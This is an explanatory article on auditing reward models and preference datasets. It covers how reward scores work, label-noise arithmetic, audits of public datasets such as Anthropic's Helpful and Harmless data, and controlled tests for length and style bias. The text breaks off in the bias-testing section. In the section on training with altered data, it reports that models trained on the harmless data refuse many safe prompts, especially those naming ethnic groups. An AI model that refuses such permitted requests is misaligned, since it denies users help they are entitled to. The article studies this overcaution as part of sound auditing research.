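# Third-party auditing of reward models and preference datasets

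## What reward models and preference datasets are, and what an auditor examines

A reward model is an AI model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for the kinds of answers labelled as better in its training data. Developers use these numbers to train chat assistants. A language model fresh from pretraining can continue web text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Reward models are one of the main tools for training it to do so. A reward model learns from a preference dataset, which is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

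The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model. The paper dates the standard method to 2017, and by 2023 developers had used it to train GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. Companies that build such models seldom let outsiders see the data or the reward models, but a fair number of datasets and reward models are public, and outside auditing began with these.

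### From the annotator's screen to the assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected its early preference pairs. A crowdworker typed a message asking for help with a written task, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers, and indicated how strong the preference was. The worker then continued the conversation, and a typical conversation yielded about four pairs. For a second dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer.

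Much of what workers did on the screen is left out of the reward model's training data. The Anthropic team dropped the pairs with the weakest stated preference and gave the rest equal weight, so each remaining record contains a prompt, two answers and one bit showing which answer the worker preferred. The team also left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers and did not expect them to check facts. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

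A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it puts out one number instead of text. To connect numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores imply a 50% chance that A is preferred. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, rising to 88% at two points and about 95% at three. During training, the reward model is penalized on each pair by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that was chosen. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out this loss. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Small corrections to reduce the penalty, repeated over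 thousands or millions of pairs, raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt changes no predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and remarks that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". In an example from Skywork, a Chinese developer of open reward models, the prompt is an arithmetic problem about sharing apples among three children. The correct answer scores 23.0, and an answer that divides by two instead of three scores 3.6. The 23.0 has no unit, and nobody can usefully compare it with the score of a poem written for another prompt. The 19.4-point gap is informative but hard to take literally, because the formula converts it to odds of more than 250 million to one in favor of the correct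 answer, far beyond anything that human labels could confirm.

An auditor can test whether smaller score gaps match real choices. Bai et al. did this on pairs held back from training. The predictions of a reward model trained on helpfulness alone fitted the workers' choices very well, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. Without such a test, an auditor can't assume that a gap of 2 means the same thing in two reward models.

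In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The algorithm has no access to the reasons behind a score, so if the reward model scores longer answers slightly higher regardless of content, the assistant will tend to write longer answers.

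Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, making each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. An auditor then has no scoring model to test, but anyone with both the trained assistant and the version from before DPO can compute an implied score (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

### What else can act as the reward

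A reward signal is anything that scores answers during training. A reward model is one kind. Another is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that grades answers, often against a written rubric. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early attempt to get harmlessness from AI feedback instead of human labels, which are slow and expensive. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as a judge to label a dataset. GPT-4 was given four answers at a time and a written standard for every mark, and was asked to score each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a rationale for each score.

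Automatic checkers, which compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a program against tests, have become common in the training of reasoning models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences; a unit test cannot determine whether a story is engaging, for example. Ratings from ordinary users are another source of feedback. Casper and his co-authors expect companies to turn to these ratings because they are cheap, and warn that the data can be biased or deliberately poisoned.

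What an auditor examines depends on where the reward comes from. If it comes from an AI judge, the auditor examines both the rubric and the model that applies it, because changing either changes the reward. If it comes from a checker, the auditor examines a piece of code. A modern assistant may have been trained on several of these signals in turn. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the training of Olmo 3, an assistant from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, includes a DPO stage on preference pairs, followed by a stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

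### The released datasets and models

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data belong to the first generation of general-purpose preference datasets. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series also uses human labels, but collects them under tighter control. For the third version, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of answers and briefly justify their choice. The seven options covered degrees of preference up to "much better" for either answer, and a verdict that neither was valid. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. The previous version, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, came with a trained reward model.

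In 2024, Skywork built a preference dataset by filtering existing public datasets down to about 80,000 pairs. Humans labelled only 13,930 of these and GPT-4 another 8,504. ArmoRM, an earlier public reward model, labelled the remaining 59,539, close to three quarters of the total. For its second generation, Skywork started with a pool of 40 million pairs, used a small set of human-verified labels to guide AI labellers, and kept 26 million pairs for training.

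The Allen Institute has published both reward models and preference data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the reward models while building a new benchmark, described in *RewardBench 2*. The preference data for Olmo 3 are unusual because no judge compared the two answers in almost half of the pairs. Those pairs come from a heuristic called delta learning, which pairs one answer with a deliberately worse one. The heuristic is based on the theory, explained in *Olmo 3* (2025), that the quality of such data depends mainly on the difference between the two answers.

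| Artifact and maker | Size | Who or what labelled | Public | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless data (Anthropic, 2022) | About 162,000 pairs collected | Crowdworkers | Data | Bai and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback and UltraRM (Tsinghua University and partners, 2023) | 340,025 pairs; reward model with 13 billion parameters | GPT-4 | Data and weights | Cui and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (NVIDIA, 2024) | 9,125 pairs; reward model with 70 billion parameters | Human annotators | Data and weights | *HelpSteer2-Preference* |
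| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA, 2025) | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions | Data | Wang and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward (Skywork, 2024) | 81,973 pairs; reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters | ArmoRM, humans, GPT-4 | Data and weights | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Skywork, 2025) | Eight reward models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Humans and AI models | Weights | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
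| RewardBench 2 reward models (Allen Institute, 2025) | Seven reward models, 8 and 70 billion parameters | (models only) | Weights | Malik and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 preference data, 7B Instruct version (Allen Institute, 2025) | 260,000 pairs | Heuristic for 125,000; GPT-4.1 for 125,000; 10,000 multi-turn pairs | Data, and the weights of the assistant | *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* |

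The second-to-last column matters a good deal to an auditor. An auditor who has only the weights can measure what a reward model does but can't trace its behaviour to particular labels. For Skywork's second generation, the Skywork repository offers eight models and their licences but no dataset. By contrast, Olmo 3's data is published, and *WildTrace* (2026) used it to repeat Olmo 3's DPO stage.

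The version of a dataset or model also matters. Skywork advises anyone evaluating on the RewardBench benchmark to use version 0.2 of its first dataset and models instead of version 0.1, because of contamination (overlap between training and test data). Old datasets and models also stay in use, so a flaw in a two-year-old dataset can still enter new systems. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) takes training pairs from Skywork's 80,000-pair dataset and from HelpSteer3. Among the five public reward models examined in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the most downloaded dedicated reward model was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter version 0.2, from 2024.

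### Labels, base model, training

When a reward model gives a score that looks wrong, the cause may lie in the labels. Skywork's developers ran into this with ArmoRM, which often rated a small Llama model's answers above those of much larger models. They suspected a bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from all scores in the small model's set and 0.05 from those in one other set to bring the score distributions into the order they thought right. This changed which pairs entered the dataset, but ArmoRM still determined the label within each pair. The developers also assumed that larger models write better answers, which an outside auditor might want to test.

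The base model is the language model from which the reward model is trained, and the reward model inherits the effects of the base model's earlier training. Malik and her co-authors found in controlled experiments that different base models, even within one model family, produce reward models that differ in ability. Their four 8-billion-parameter reward models in the benchmark's main results, each built on a different version of Llama 3.1, scored between 68.2 and 72.8 points.

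Then there is the training of the reward model: the mix of data, the loss, the number of passes. Anthropic's team found that a reward model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and the reverse, while training on both kinds of pair together largely cured the problem. Neither set of labels had to be wrong for that to happen. (Optimising an assistant against the finished reward model can create further faults, but those appear in the assistant.)

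Distinguishing these three sources matters because the remedies differ. Relabelling, for example, does not fix a preference that came from the base model. The cleanest way to tell them apart is to hold two fixed and vary the third, which takes open data and some computing power. Comparing released models takes less computing power, but the results are easy to misread because so many of the models are related. Liu and his co-authors found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench in 2025 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or highly similar training data. INF-ORM, a prominent model from a developer other than Skywork, was trained on Skywork's preference pairs with GPT-4o ratings of preference strength added. A bias found in both INF-ORM and a Skywork model may therefore have a single source.

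### What makes something a third-party audit

Developers mostly compare reward models by benchmark. RewardBench 2, for instance, has about 1,900 prompts with four answers each. On most prompts, the reward model earns credit if it scores the one correct answer highest, so guessing would yield 25%. The overall score averages results across six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and is useful for ranking models.

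An audit here means a test of a reward model or preference dataset against a stated norm, carried out by someone independent of its maker. The norm may be a promise in the documentation, a legal duty, or a principle that the auditor defends openly, such as that an answer should not score higher merely because it names a man instead of a woman. Bai and his co-authors tested a similar principle. They filled short sentences about 76 occupations with matched words for men and women, and found that scores differed at least as much between words for the same gender as between words for different genders. The test was sensible and its norm was clear, but it counts as an internal evaluation because Anthropic ran it on its own reward model.

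A third party is a person or organisation that neither built the reward model or dataset nor answers to those who did. Some third parties are more independent than others. A university group working from a public download can choose its questions and publish what it likes. If the developer pays a firm and sets the scope of its audit, the firm has less freedom, even if it gets far more access.

Benchmark results can serve as evidence in an audit but cannot replace one. A reward model may rank nearly all of a benchmark's answers correctly and still treat some group of people worse in cases the benchmark doesn't cover. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports the finding stated in its title.

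An auditor with a public dataset first reads it to learn what requests the prompts contain, who or what labelled the pairs, and what instructions the labellers were given. If a reward model is available, the auditor next tests whether length, formatting or tone changes the score when the content stays the same, then looks for biases that nobody has yet identified and for the values and groups that the scores favour. The maker has usually published a benchmark result, so the auditor checks whether it can be trusted, and then whether any of the flaws found so far appear in the behaviour of an assistant trained on the signal. The same questions apply to the private reward signals of AI companies, but the auditor must first establish how much access each question requires, from scores alone to the full training records, what contract or facility could provide that access, and whether any law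 obliges a developer to grant it.

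## Auditing a preference dataset: content, labels and annotators

An auditor of a preference dataset first reads a random sample, then classifies each chosen answer as acceptable or not, regardless of the answer it beat. Next, the auditor looks for features that separate chosen from rejected answers across the whole dataset and has new annotators relabel a subset. If the release shows who labelled what, the auditor also checks for patterns that come from the annotators. Finally, the auditor can train small models on altered copies of the data to see whether a suspected flaw changes their behaviour.

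Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, took most of these steps with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. To the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first external audit of a preference dataset. By then, researchers had cited the data more than 1,000 times and developers had trained over 200 models on it.

### Reading and classifying a sample

The helpful part makes up about 73% of the dataset and shares almost no subject matter with the harmless part, in which workers tried to provoke bad answers. Words like "oregano" and "squash" are typical of the helpful part, while slurs and crime vocabulary are typical of the harmless part. Chehbouni's team also counted 50 identity terms in the prompts. "Old", "young" and "American" appear disproportionately in the helpful part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless part. A model trained on both parts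 could learn to associate some groups with requests it should refuse.

The provocations vary widely in seriousness. The team sorted them into ten clusters, including theft, privacy, violence and racist language. One cluster held innocuous prompts, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. Anthropic had deliberately not defined harm for workers, hoping for more diverse data. Since the records don't include severity, a conversation about farts counts as much in training as one about a violent crime.

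The researchers read 400 conversations and settled on three categories of answer. They then hand-sorted a random 10% (4,200) of the roughly 42,000 conversations that workers had marked as the more harmless of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant misunderstood the question, repeated it, or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

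With 4,200 conversations, the sampling error on the 11.8% is about one percentage point either way. Errors of judgement are harder to bound, because the annotators were the paper's own authors and only one of them read each conversation. A second reader might have moved some answers between "unhelpful" and "acceptable", but only a great many such changes would make acceptable answers the majority.

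### Less bad and good

The 43.7% is not an error rate, because when both answers in a pair are harmful, a label favouring the milder one is correct as a comparison. Chehbouni and her co-authors acknowledge that the data record only relative judgements. A reward model can still learn something useful from such a pair, because its training uses only the difference between the two scores.

How much absolute quality matters depends on how developers use the data. Chehbouni's team followed the common practice of training each model to imitate the chosen answers before applying DPO, so any harmful chosen answer was a bad example. Even a reward model has little basis for scoring good refusals if they are rare in its training data.

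Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, show what happens when somebody converts the relative labels into absolute ones. They searched 11 safety datasets for label errors without knowing the true labels. Their software represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and assumes that close neighbours share the same true label. It estimates how often annotators gave the wrong label from how often neighbouring labels agree, then flags the labels that are least consistent with their neighbours. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average and 15.11% in Anthropic's harmless data, the highest share in any of the datasets.

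Zhu and colleagues converted Anthropic's pairs into single labels by marking the chosen conversation in each pair harmless and the rejected one harmful. The software then estimated that truly harmless and truly harmful conversations had the same 50.2% chance of being labeled "harmless", so the labels contained no information about whether a conversation was harmful in itself. The researchers attribute this mainly to splitting the pairs, since both conversations in a pair can be harmful. The 15.11% figure is therefore weak evidence of how carefully Anthropic's workers compared answers.

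Many users of the dataset pay little attention to how it was made. Chehbouni's team surveyed 100 papers that cite it, using Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which favours well-known work. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a general benchmark for preference training or cited the original paper as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic had described this trade-off as a possible limitation, but researchers tend to treat it as an unavoidable consequence of safety. The auditors object that some of the lost helpfulness comes from the data. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks how to kill someone, but that conflict doesn't explain why a model refuses a safe question that mentions an ethnic group.

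### What separates chosen from rejected answers

The simplest way to compare chosen and rejected answers is to pick a feature, such as apologies, and count it in both. This finds only what the auditor thought to look for. Newer methods produce the list of features automatically. Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a preference dataset into a short set of written principles, which may expose annotator biases. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the text itself:

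1. They compute an embedding of each answer and subtract one from the other, which gives a numerical description of how the two answers differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-expresses each difference in terms of 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". The researchers test each description on other pairs and drop those that do not fit.
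4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first three steps show which preferences the dataset can measure, without using the labels. If the answers being compared never differ in their attitude to religion, the labels can't show which attitude annotators prefer. PRISM and Community Alignment, for example, both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled answers from 21 language models, and these differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content.

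The fourth step shows what annotators preferred. In Anthropic's data, the win rate is 14 percentage points lower for answers that express uncertainty or deflect the question, and also for answers that go along with violent or illegal requests. The strongest effect in data from LMArena, a site where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, is that refusals have a win rate 31 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found many in which a correct refusal of a toxic request lost to an unsafe answer. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below chance, to 46.2%, and its results on other subjects stayed about the same.

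The datasets also contradict one another. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena but lower them in Anthropic's data, so a developer who mixes the three trains on opposing signals. (On LMArena, headings and lists add 19 points, a style preference that a reward model can easily absorb.)

A feature's description still needs checking against examples. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The pairs suggest that these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. Another major limitation is that Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. On the remaining questions, the features achieved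 about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing.

### Relabelling and the arithmetic of noise

Relabelling shows how often a second opinion differs from the first. To interpret the result, suppose that each pair has a right answer and that random mistakes have reversed a fraction p of the labels. A perfect reward model, which always picks the right answer, then agrees with only 1 − p of the labels. With 20% reversed, it scores 80%. A reward model that is right with probability a agrees with the labels at a rate of

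agreement = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

because it also matches a label when both are wrong. Solving for a gives (agreement − p) / (1 − 2p). If a model agrees with 72% of labels and 20% of them are wrong, it is actually right on about 87% of pairs.

Two annotators who independently make mistakes at rate p agree with each other in (1 − p)² + p² of cases, which is lower than their individual accuracy of 1 − p. Label noise also limits the gap between the scores a reward model gives two responses. The Bradley–Terry formula fits how often annotators prefer each response, so even on an obvious pair the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p.

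| Labels reversed at random | Agreement of a perfect reward model with the labels | Agreement between two such annotators | Best-fitting score gap on an obvious pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | No limit |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 60% | 52% | 0.41 |

The same arithmetic applies to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If both groups were equally error-prone, each would have been wrong on roughly a quarter of the pairs. If the researchers were always right, the workers would have been wrong on 37%. Both figures assume each pair has a right answer, which is doubtful for many pairs.

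The last column of the table helps to explain the results of an experiment by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They reversed labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy held up fairly well until they had reversed 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, a 7-billion-parameter model kept 93.3% of its best accuracy on UltraFeedback, but only 78.9% on the Helpful and Harmless data. Its predicted probabilities also drifted towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, and random noise shrinks the gap between them long before it reverses their order, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the labels are clean.

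Shen and colleagues propose measuring this resistance to noise whenever somebody releases a dataset, along with how much better models do when trained on the full dataset rather than a small part of it, and how similar the two answers in each pair are. On the safety questions of the RewardBench benchmark, models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset, did better than models trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The two answers are much more alike in Anthropic's pairs than in UltraFeedback's, though in the larger models this made little difference to accuracy. The models' confidence also collapsed faster on Anthropic's data as the noise increased, which the researchers take as a hint that its labels were noisier to begin with.

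None of this shows which labels are wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human label on every pair in the Helpful and Harmless data with the preferences of eight public reward models. All eight models disagreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed with it on another 18.7%. Together, these pairs make up 39% of the harmless data and 21% of the helpful data.

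The researchers then drew 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, and had three people label each one and explain their reasons. Unlike Anthropic's workers, these annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". From the 480 judgements and the notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable feedback:

- plain mistakes by the original worker;
- questions whose answer depends on the user's taste;
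- different views of what makes an answer good, such as answering directly or first asking for details;
- the same view, but different thresholds for how bad a flaw has to be;
- harmful suggestions in both answers;
- misinformation or irrelevance in both answers.

In one plain mistake, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needs, while the rejected one suggests a dog bed and toys. Such mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label. If that share held for the whole 7.1%, these mistakes would affect at most 4.6% of the dataset, but the estimate comes from only 40 sampled pairs. When the new annotators disagreed with one another, the main causes were different thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) and matters of taste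 (28%). Relabelling can correct plain mistakes, but questions of taste have no right answer. For pairs with two bad answers, Yeh and colleagues recommend offering annotators a "both are bad" option, which resembles the "neither is valid" verdict in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3.

Reward models and error-detection algorithms can both be wrong about which labels are errors. Zhu and colleagues tested their software on a dataset of online comments by having in-house annotators review 1,000 labels that it had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. The annotators confirmed 415 errors among the flagged labels and found another 189 among the unflagged ones. The paper reports a detection rate of 69%, since the software had flagged 415 of these 604 errors. But unflagged labels made up half of the test and about 95% of the full dataset. Weighting the results to match the full dataset implies that the software finds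 roughly one error in ten.

The format of the question affects the labels too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate course label 720 pairs from Anthropic's data in two formats. They rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 in one, and chose between the two answers or declared no preference in the other. Two people judged each item. Agreement was similar in both formats, although developers usually assume that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Two annotators had the same preference on 59% of pairs when comparing and on 54% when the researchers inferred it from ratings. The same person's preference matched across the two formats only 60% of the time, and few pairs were highly contentious in both. Some of that mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task in the same format.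 Still, an auditor who relabels with a rating scale may mistake effects of the format change for labeling errors.

### Patterns that come from the annotators

The arithmetic above assumes random mistakes, which largely cancel out in a large dataset, but annotator artifacts do not if they all push in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such artifacts by comparing the scores each person gave to similar items. It used PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an identical exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help.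 Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

The paper borrows a distinction from survey research to interpret such cases. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A *constructed preference* is one the person forms on the spot, influenced by the wording or whatever comes to mind. Of 44 cases in which the same person scored identical content very differently, the paper classes 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that most annotations lack an opinion behind them.

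In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who averages everyone's ratings therefore ends up with a more permissive standard than the consistent annotators would set, without having chosen it. This doesn't establish that the stricter standard is correct. Someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, so the scale may produce part of the correlation between consistency and higher harm ratings. The paper also leaves open whether filtering annotators leads to better reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as the explanation. Demographic and psychological traits hardly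 predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer cannot easily screen for inconsistency in advance.

Consistency tests can't detect an annotator who consistently misreads the instructions. Someone who always understands "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". To find such misreadings, auditors have to compare groups across several related items or interview annotators about how they read the instructions.

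A more speculative concern is that strain changes how an annotator judges. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that after long exposure to distressing material, annotators may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. Suppose this affects 20% of annotations and makes the validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in them. The overall preference for that answer then rises from 50% to 53%, and collecting more data under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. This adds about 0.12 to the score gap between the validating answer and its alternative. If a developer trains an assistant with a penalty of 0.1 for drifting from the starting model, the odds of the validating answer would rise by a factor of about 3.3 at the theoretical optimum.

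People who work for the same contractor under the same conditions may also shift together, in which case they would still agree with one another and quality control based on agreement would not detect the change. This is so far a hypothesis with invented numbers. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the paper presents no evidence that strain has altered any preference dataset. According to the paper, the hypothesis would be weakened if labels stayed stable over time after the auditor had accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

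Most of these tests need more than prompts, answers and labels:

| Check | What the release must include |
|---|---|
| Reading, absolute classification, feature comparison, relabelling | Prompts, answers and labels |
| Does a person judge the same item the same way later? | Annotator identifiers and repeated items |
| Does wording change a person's judgement? | Annotator identifiers and equivalent items in different words |
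| Does the order of the answers matter? | The order shown, varied at random |
| Do individuals want different things? | Annotator identifiers and many labels per person |
| Do judgements drift during a work session? | Annotator identifiers and timestamps |
| Do labels shift after new instructions? | Timestamps and the dates of the changes |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that timestamps are often available, annotator identifiers are not reliably available, and records of workload or earlier exposure are usually missing. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the more widely used ones lack the necessary repetitions. Anthropic's records contain one binary label per pair, so they support only the checks in the first row.

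Community Alignment does include annotator identifiers, and Movva and colleagues used them to see how much annotators differ. Formatting was the most divisive feature. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Without identifiers, an auditor couldn't distinguish that minority's preference from noise.

### Errors in AI-made labels

AI labelling avoids errors caused by fatigue, but a processing error can affect thousands of labels at once. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting training data, found one in UltraFeedback when they sorted the examples by the score of the chosen answer and noticed that some top-scoring answers were poor. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were highly negative, yet the recorded overall score was the maximum, 10. Argilla soon found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and narrowed the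 problem down to about 2,000 examples. Since UltraFeedback contains four answers per prompt, one false 10 can corrupt three pairs. The contradiction was easy to see because the release included the critiques; with only "chosen" and "rejected" labels, each case would have looked like a strange preference.

Converting scores into pairs can also hide a decision. A widely used version of UltraFeedback reduces GPT-4's four scores for each answer to a single label per prompt. If the more helpful answer is less safe, the label has to favour either helpfulness or safety. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scores 500 random examples to examine this choice and concludes that the single labels encode a value trade-off.

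Agreement among AI labellers is weak evidence that their labels are right. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than people did, but the models' labels correlated only moderately with human preferences and poorly matched human judgements of how much better one answer was. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes. The same caution applies to agreement among the committee of eight reward models.

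### Training on altered copies of the data

A flaw in a dataset matters most if models learn it. Chehbouni's team tested whether they do with three older language models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, which had not had extensive safety training that could confound the results. They trained each model separately on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a copy without prompts containing any of the 50 identity terms. They then counted refusals on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that often sound dangerous.

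| Training data | GPT-2: refuses safe / unsafe prompts | Pythia: safe / unsafe | OPT: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Full dataset | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Without identity terms | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Models trained on the harmless data learned to refuse requests, including many safe ones. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts mentioning African Americans and 88% of those mentioning Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". These differences broadly follow the uneven distribution of the terms in the training data. Removing the terms lowered the refusal rate for almost all groups.

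The link to identity terms is less certain than the effect of the harmless data as a whole. All three models also refused fewer *unsafe* prompts after training on the filtered copy, so part of the improvement may come from having less refusal data of any kind. Pythia even refused slightly more safe XSTest prompts. A fairer control would have removed the same number of pairs at random. Some of the "refusals" may also be failures to understand, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part. The team links this to the many chosen answers in which the assistant had failed to understand the question.

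The same kind of experiment can show whether correcting the labels helps. Yeh and colleagues reversed the label wherever all eight reward models disagreed with it. In the harmless part, they also deleted the pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label. They then trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cleaned data and another on the original. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the answers from the model trained on cleaned data better or equally good 77% of the time.

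Reversing labels was risky in another study, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The method with the highest average score on all four deleted every pair whose label most of a committee of six reward models disagreed with. Reversing those same labels instead gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deletion raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversal cut it to 3.2. Wrongly reversing a pair does more harm than wrongly deleting it, because the model learns the opposite of what the annotator meant instead of just losing one example. However, another reward model assigned these average scores, so a bias it shares with the committee would look like an improvement.

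## Testing a reward model for length, style and tone biases

A preference dataset shows only what a reward model could have learned, so an auditor has to test the model itself to find out what it did learn. In the basic test, the auditor changes one feature of an answer, such as its length, and measures how the score changes. This requires access only to the model's scores.

### The controlled test

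The test has five steps:

1. State the norm. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem should score higher than an incorrect one, however long either of them is.
2. Build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in one feature only.
3. Score both versions with the same prompt.
4. Subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it, and average the differences over all pairs.
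5. Calculate a confidence interval for the average.

The average is the bias strength. For n pairs,

bias strength = (1/n) × Σ [r(prompt, answer with feature) − r(prompt, answer without feature)]

A positive value means the reward model favours the feature, and a negative value means it penalises it. A value near zero means no effect on average, although opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out.

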